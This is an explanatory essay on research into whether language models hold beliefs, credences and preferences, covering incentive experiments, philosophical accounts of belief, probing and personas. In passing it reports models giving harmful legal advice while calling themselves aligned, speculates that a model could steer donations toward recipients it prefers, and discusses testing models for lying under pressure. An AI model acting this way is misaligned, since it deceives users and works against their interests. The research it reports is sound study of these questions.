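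The researchers then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, a winning essay on bike lanes would save 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote two entries, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the reward.

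Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

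The 95% confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so their average benefit over chance is unlikely to exceed about four points. The instruction to try harder added 27 points. The benefit of preferred outcomes did not increase when the two rewards differed more in utility or when the models could reason before writing an essay.

Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but had too little data to detect a small one.

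These results count against treating the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues whenever it can. They also show that a high score on left-out choices establishes little about how a model will act, since utilities that predicted 94% of those choices barely predicted the quality of the writing.

### Why a preference might not change effort

People's stated preferences don't reliably predict their effort either. Someone may say that relationships matter more than income and still take the better-paid job, and a student who loves pandas might write much the same essay whether or not pandas benefit. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* includes no human comparison, citing scope and budget, so its experiment cannot show that models differ from people in this respect. But some rewards were as large as 1,000 human lives, and most people would presumably take more care over an essay if they believed that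 so much depended on it.

The models may have recognized that the competition was fake, as a commenter on the post suggested. The published reply was that harmful rewards changed the models' writing within the same story, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning. The evidence from their reasoning is more convincing, because a mention of bioweapons could disrupt a model's writing even if the model thought the competition was fake.

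The instruction to try harder easily improved on the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. Preferred outcomes brought no such improvement. A model might still always try equally hard, in the sense that it aims for whatever standard its instructions set and ignores what happens afterwards. On established tests of science, mathematics and programming, even a strong appeal for effort made no difference, which suggests that models do their best there by default. Such tests leave little room for a preference to affect the results, and the same may be true of Slama and colleagues' reading questions.

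Training could also have taught assistants not to respond to such offers, since developers want them to help every user well, whoever benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress preferences when a task involves helping a user. If so, the preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings and little else. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of training. If training suppresses the preferences, rewards should have a larger effect on the earlier versions.

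The harmful rewards, however, show that a stated outcome can affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from anything the fitted utilities measure. They conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable where the danger would come from extra effort, but less so for advice, because a model can steer donations towards the recipients it prefers without working harder.

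### Preferences that carry over between tasks

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Five models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, each model chose between two tasks and then carried out the one it had chosen. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other one. Ratings also correlated with the judged quality of the work, at 0.33 to 0.41.

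The link with quality is weak evidence of motivation, because the tasks differed. A model asked to count to a billion may rate the task low and do it badly because the task suits language models poorly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same. When Nahum and colleagues changed only the words before a task, telling a model that its effort was pointless made its work worse, but rewards, threats and encouragement did not consistently improve it. This fits the incentive study, in which instructions about effort had far more influence than rewards.

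Preferences may carry over better between situations that require similar decisions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the interests of the group or the environment. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. But preferences and decision habits fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in the others.

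This supports the idea that a model's actions can reveal priorities that its answers to isolated questions do not. However, Abels and colleagues had assigned each player a persona with specified priorities, such as concern for the environment. The consistency between games could therefore come from following the same instructions each time rather than from the model's own priorities.

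## What holding a belief requires, and what would hold it

What it takes to have a belief or a goal partly determines whether a calibrated frequency or a well-fitted utility function is evidence of one. Some philosophers look only at behaviour, some look for a suitable state inside the system, and some allow for cases in between. They also disagree about what would hold the belief, because "the model" can mean the weights, a single conversation or a character the model plays.

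### Beliefs as predictions of behaviour

People often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires amounts to being predictable in this way, a view known as interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT in 2025. In their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that interpretationism requires patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, but no matching states inside it.

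An aggregate statistic can therefore be enough to attribute a belief, provided that it predicts what the system does. The number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case predicted single decisions and bets, so an interpretationist can accept it as a degree of belief. The 70% in the opening case is harder to accept as one, because it may come from a divided system, in which each sample is certain of its own answer. A credence of 0.7 would then wrongly predict that even the samples that answered "no" will bet on "yes", whereas attributing certainty to each sample would predict every bet correctly. In that case, an interpretationist has more reason to treat the 100 samples as separate believers than as one.

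Interpreting a system as having beliefs includes deciding how many believers to count. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

A common objection to interpretationism, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that it attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. For example, a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and believed that it was colder. An interpretationist can answer that a simple description of the switch predicts the thermostat just as well, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. They can add that nobody can predict a chatbot by calculating what billions of weights will do. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What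 We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief.

### Rival descriptions of the same choices

Decision theorists have a formal method for inferring beliefs from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, including transitivity, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences. Such results, called representation theorems, seem to imply that a researcher who finds sufficiently consistent choices has also found beliefs.

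The objection is that the theorem shows only that a description fits, and that other descriptions fit too. Lyle Zynda made this point in 2000 by constructing degrees of belief that break the probability axioms but lead to the same choices when combined with utilities by a different rule. Suppose Ana's degrees of belief are 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. She multiplies each payoff by her degree of belief, so a ticket that pays $10 if it rains is worth $7 to her. Ben's degrees of belief are 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58 instead of 1. He multiplies each payoff by the square root of his degree of belief, so the ticket is also worth $7 to him. If all his degrees of belief are the squares of Ana's, he will agree with her about every other bet too.

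In another rival description, the value of money depends on the circumstances. Suppose Carla is indifferent between $30 if it rains and $70 if it stays dry. She may have a credence of 0.7 in rain and value a dollar equally in any weather, since 0.7 × 30 = 0.3 × 70. Or she may have a credence of 0.5 in rain and find money 7/3 times as useful when it rains, perhaps because she needs a taxi. Savage rules out the second description by assuming that an outcome's value does not depend on the weather. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg concluded in 2011 that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief are or that rational people must have coherent ones.

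An interpretationist can reply that Ana and Ben differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If no possible behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions, they don't conflict, and we can use the simpler one. When descriptions predict different behaviour, observing more behaviour can decide between them. For example, if Carla's credence in rain is 0.5, she should say "50%" when asked how likely rain is. Smolin and Wilder relied on this kind of evidence when they compared models' decisions with their stated probabilities.

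The reply works well against invented alternatives such as Ben's, but less well against the mixtures of orderings that researchers have fitted to models' choices, because these are more than a change of notation and sometimes predict better than a single ordering does. It also works only if behaviour is all that matters. If a machine physically stored 0.49 and took its square root before each bet, many people would say that Ben's description was the true one and Ana's was only equivalent to it.

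### Beliefs as inner states

Representationalists hold that a belief is a state inside the system that carries information about the world and helps to produce behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without explaining the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, separate programs that read a network's internal activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

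A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that to show this, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, when researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models became worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

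Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic or the probability axioms, extends to combinations of claims, and stays the same when someone rephrases a claim.
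- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Researchers look inside models partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people work badly on models. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and change every number inside an open model, which they cannot do with a brain.

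None of the conditions is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had found something other than truth. Coherence is not enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracked the truth. As for uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found signs that models encode truth differently in positive and negated statements about cities.

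Use is the condition that averages cannot test. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it by imagining that someone asks a model what to take outside in the rain. If researchers change the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that state. An answer frequency can be accurate and coherent, but the researcher computes it after the model has finished, so it cannot have guided any of the answers. On this account, the frequency can only be evidence of an inner state. Tsvilodub and colleagues came much closer to what the account requires when they inserted a belief about a user and checked whether the flight recommendations changed.

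### Partial patterns of belief

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account, in which believing something means being disposed to speak, act, reason and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Any inner mechanism will do if it produces this pattern. But people often have only part of the pattern. A commuter may tell anyone who asks that the bus now leaves at 8:10, yet keep arriving at the stop for the old 8:00 departure. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. Whether the commuter believes that the timetable has changed has no correct yes-or-no answer, and the best way to describe the case is to list which dispositions are present and which are missing.

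The models that consistently described themselves as aligned while giving harmful legal advice fit this description well. The account also distinguishes two things the 70% in the opening case could mean. Someone with a credence of 0.7 has a complete pattern of dispositions: they say "probably", accept bets at good odds and are mildly surprised to be wrong. A system that flatly asserts "yes" in 70 conversations and "no" in 30 has part of the pattern for believing yes and part of the one for believing no. The 70% then measures how common the first disposition is, not a moderate degree of confidence.

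This approach doesn't work for tests that require a yes-or-no answer about belief. Detecting a lie, for example, requires knowing whether a false statement contradicts what the speaker believes, and "in between" doesn't settle that. "In between" may still be the right answer for a model whose neutral answers conflict. The MASK test treats such a model as having no belief.

### Whether current methods measure credences

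Researchers who report a model's confidence seldom say which account of belief they have in mind. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such reports:

1. Researchers generally mean them literally, as descriptions of credences that models have.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
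3. Even if models have credences, current methods may not track them.

Keeling and Street argue for the literal reading because many of these researchers want to build honest models. A model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and the researchers say this would not be enough. Keeling and Street also think the researchers mean mental states that help cause behaviour, not just numbers that summarise choices. If so, successfully predicting a model's answers does not settle whether the reports are true.

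Keeling and Street note that probes can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This doesn't show that the model has credences, because the probes would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the probes detect a belief-like state, that state might record only true or false, without any degree of confidence.

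Their doubts about measurement apply to all three common methods. A single stated confidence depends partly on chance, although this matters less for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. Answer frequencies depend on the sampling program as well as the temperature. Many programs draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 eliminates "no", and all 100 answers will be "yes".

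Keeling and Street suggest avoiding such distortions by using a temperature of 1 and no threshold. Even then, they see no explanation of why the frequencies should reveal credences. Nakkiran and colleagues' later explanation of calibration does not remove this doubt, because it does not mention credences.

Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives these probabilities to the first word of its answer:

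| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other words for yes, such as "Sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" and other words for no | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.05 |

Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50, and including its synonyms gives 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by the total probability of yes and no answers, 0.80, gives 0.75. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last is the most sensible, but it ignores "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim as clearly as "Yes" does. There is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of writing "Probably" with the confidence the word conveys. The probabilities can also change if the question begins "Is it true that", although the claim is the same.

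### What could hold a belief

If models do have beliefs, the next problem is what has them. Beckmann and Butlin review several candidates. They set aside the hardware, because one machine may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California. The others differ in what an average over fresh samples can reveal about them:

| Candidate | What it is | When the average describes it |
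|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model, the same in every conversation | Always, as an overall tendency |
| Instance | The model with the text of one conversation | When instances given the same prompt agree |
| Thread | A conversation that may pass from one model to another | When the models and their instances agree |
| Persona in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which the model plays one character | When the samples share that character and agree |
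| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character wherever it appears | When all the samples come from that character |

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of beliefs because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He prefers the thread, because some services switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

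Jonathan Birch rejects the idea of a lasting partner. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a model's computation to the next, and that this is too little to sustain a mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also reuses the internal results of its earlier steps. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token at position 101, it can draw on 64,000 channels of such results (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier positions). Some of these results resemble intentions. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

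A different model cannot reuse those results. It has to process the transcript itself and might arrive at "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider the instance a better candidate than the thread for what holds a belief.

Different beliefs may also have different holders. What a model learned in training, such as the capital of France, is available in every conversation. If a user mentions that her train leaves at six, only the instance in that conversation can use the information. Asking about her train in new conversations would not reveal it, however many answers were sampled.

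### A game of twenty questions

An instance might also hold a belief or choice that it never writes down. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues considered a chatbot that agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. An honest human player would pick an object before the first question, but the chatbot need not. When the user gives up, it can name any object that fits its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one.

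Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, turned this into an experiment. They gave a model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model ask it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the copy which target it had chosen. The main game continued without that question, so the answer could not influence later turns. They recorded the share of turns on which the named target changed:

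| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

In every case where Luo and colleagues report the figure, the model changed its target in at least 94% of games. GPT-4o changed its target in every game, yet another model checked its answers and found no contradictions among them. Random sampling cannot explain the changes in the runs without reasoning, because those runs used temperature 0. Reasoning did not reliably help, though a choice made during reasoning can guide later turns only if the reasoning text stays in the context.

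Some of the changes may be smaller than they look. If a model gives one target a probability of 0.26 and another 0.25, a tiny shift can reverse their order. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its named object on 38% of turns, but its probabilities moved only slightly between turns (an average divergence of 0.09, where 0 means no change). This suggests that it was often nearly undecided between objects, which would still mean it hadn't chosen a secret object.

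When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B to keep its later probabilities close to its first ones, the share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, but 95% of games still contained at least one change.

The game shows that an average can be accurate without being a credence. Suppose a model continues the same unfinished game 100 times, naming a penguin 60 times and an ostrich 40 times. The 60% correctly describes how the model continues that text. It cannot be 60% confidence that the secret object is a penguin, because there is no secret object for the model to be right or wrong about.

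The result doesn't generalise to everything a model might believe. A model that loses track of its object may still say correctly every time that penguins cannot fly. The "rabbit" example also suggests that an instance can keep to an unstated plan while it writes a line of verse. Luo and colleagues found that models could keep to a target when the text stated it. This again suggests that how well a model keeps to a choice over a long conversation depends heavily on what is written there.

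### Five lines of reasoning about one case

Smolin and Wilder measured how far an average over the weights can differ from the estimates individual instances would give. For each case, they drew several probability estimates from each of five reasoning texts. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of three domains, collecting 750 estimates per model in each domain. The prompts for the reasoning texts did not ask for a number, so that each text would inform the estimates without determining them.

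For each case, they asked what share of the variance came from differences between the texts:

share = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

The share was typically about 0.5. A share of 0 would mean that estimates had the same average whichever reasoning text they followed, and a share of 1 would mean that all estimates following the same text were identical.

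Suppose five texts about a patient lead to average estimates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% for kidney disease. The variance between these averages is 200. If estimates that follow the same text also have a variance of 200, differences between texts account for half of the total variance, a share of 0.5. The overall average is 30%, but the average for a given text is typically about 14 points away from it. If the instructions call for screening at 25% or above, the overall average is high enough for screening, but instances that answer after either of the first two texts would tend to decline it.

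The same figures show that spreading a fixed number of estimates over more texts makes the overall average more precise. If the texts are a random selection, five estimates from each of five texts give a standard error of √(200/5 + 200/25), or about 7 points. One estimate from each of 25 texts gives √(200/25 + 200/25), or 4 points. Repeating the final question within a few conversations therefore makes an average look more precise than it is.

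The share could be one half even if all the estimates lay between 29% and 31%, so it does not mean that the instances disagree strongly. Answers that followed one text also partly predicted answers that followed another, so instances of the same model tend to have similar but not identical beliefs. An average over many reasoning texts can describe the weights correctly and still give the wrong figure for every conversation a user has.

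### Personas as believers

Some holders of beliefs may appear in many conversations but not all, which places them between the weights and the instance. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They argue that personas are serious candidates for holding beliefs because a single conversation can shift between characters, and each character may be more coherent than the whole conversation.

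Researchers tested how a persona lasts by using a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then shifted the stored internal results of its earlier replies towards the assistant character, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model ten times out of ten. This small, preliminary test on one model suggests that a persona partly depends on an internal state that the transcript does not show.

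Beliefs may also depend on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true varies with the character it is playing. If so, an average could mix the beliefs of different personas. Suppose 80 of 100 samples come from the assistant, which answers "yes" 85% of the time, and 20 come from another persona, which answers "yes" 10% of the time. The overall share is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70, which matches neither persona's rate. A researcher who thought that personas hold beliefs would have to sort the samples by persona before counting the answers.

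One objection is that a persona is more like a personality than a person. After an iron rod damaged Phineas Gage's brain in the 19th century, people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but most of us would say the same man survived with a changed character. A new persona in a conversation also has access to everything the old one stored, much as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this favours the instance but do not think it settles the matter, because the continuity of a human body has no clear equivalent in a language model.

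The choice of holder affects what the MASK test for lying can establish. The test compares a claim that one instance makes under pressure with neutral answers from other instances. This comparison is fair if the weights or the assistant persona hold the belief. But if each instance holds its own beliefs, the instance under pressure may have reasoned its way into believing the false claim, which would make the claim a mistake rather than a lie. An evaluator could check for this by asking the same instance the neutral question after it makes the claim, although the pressure and the claim would still be in its context.
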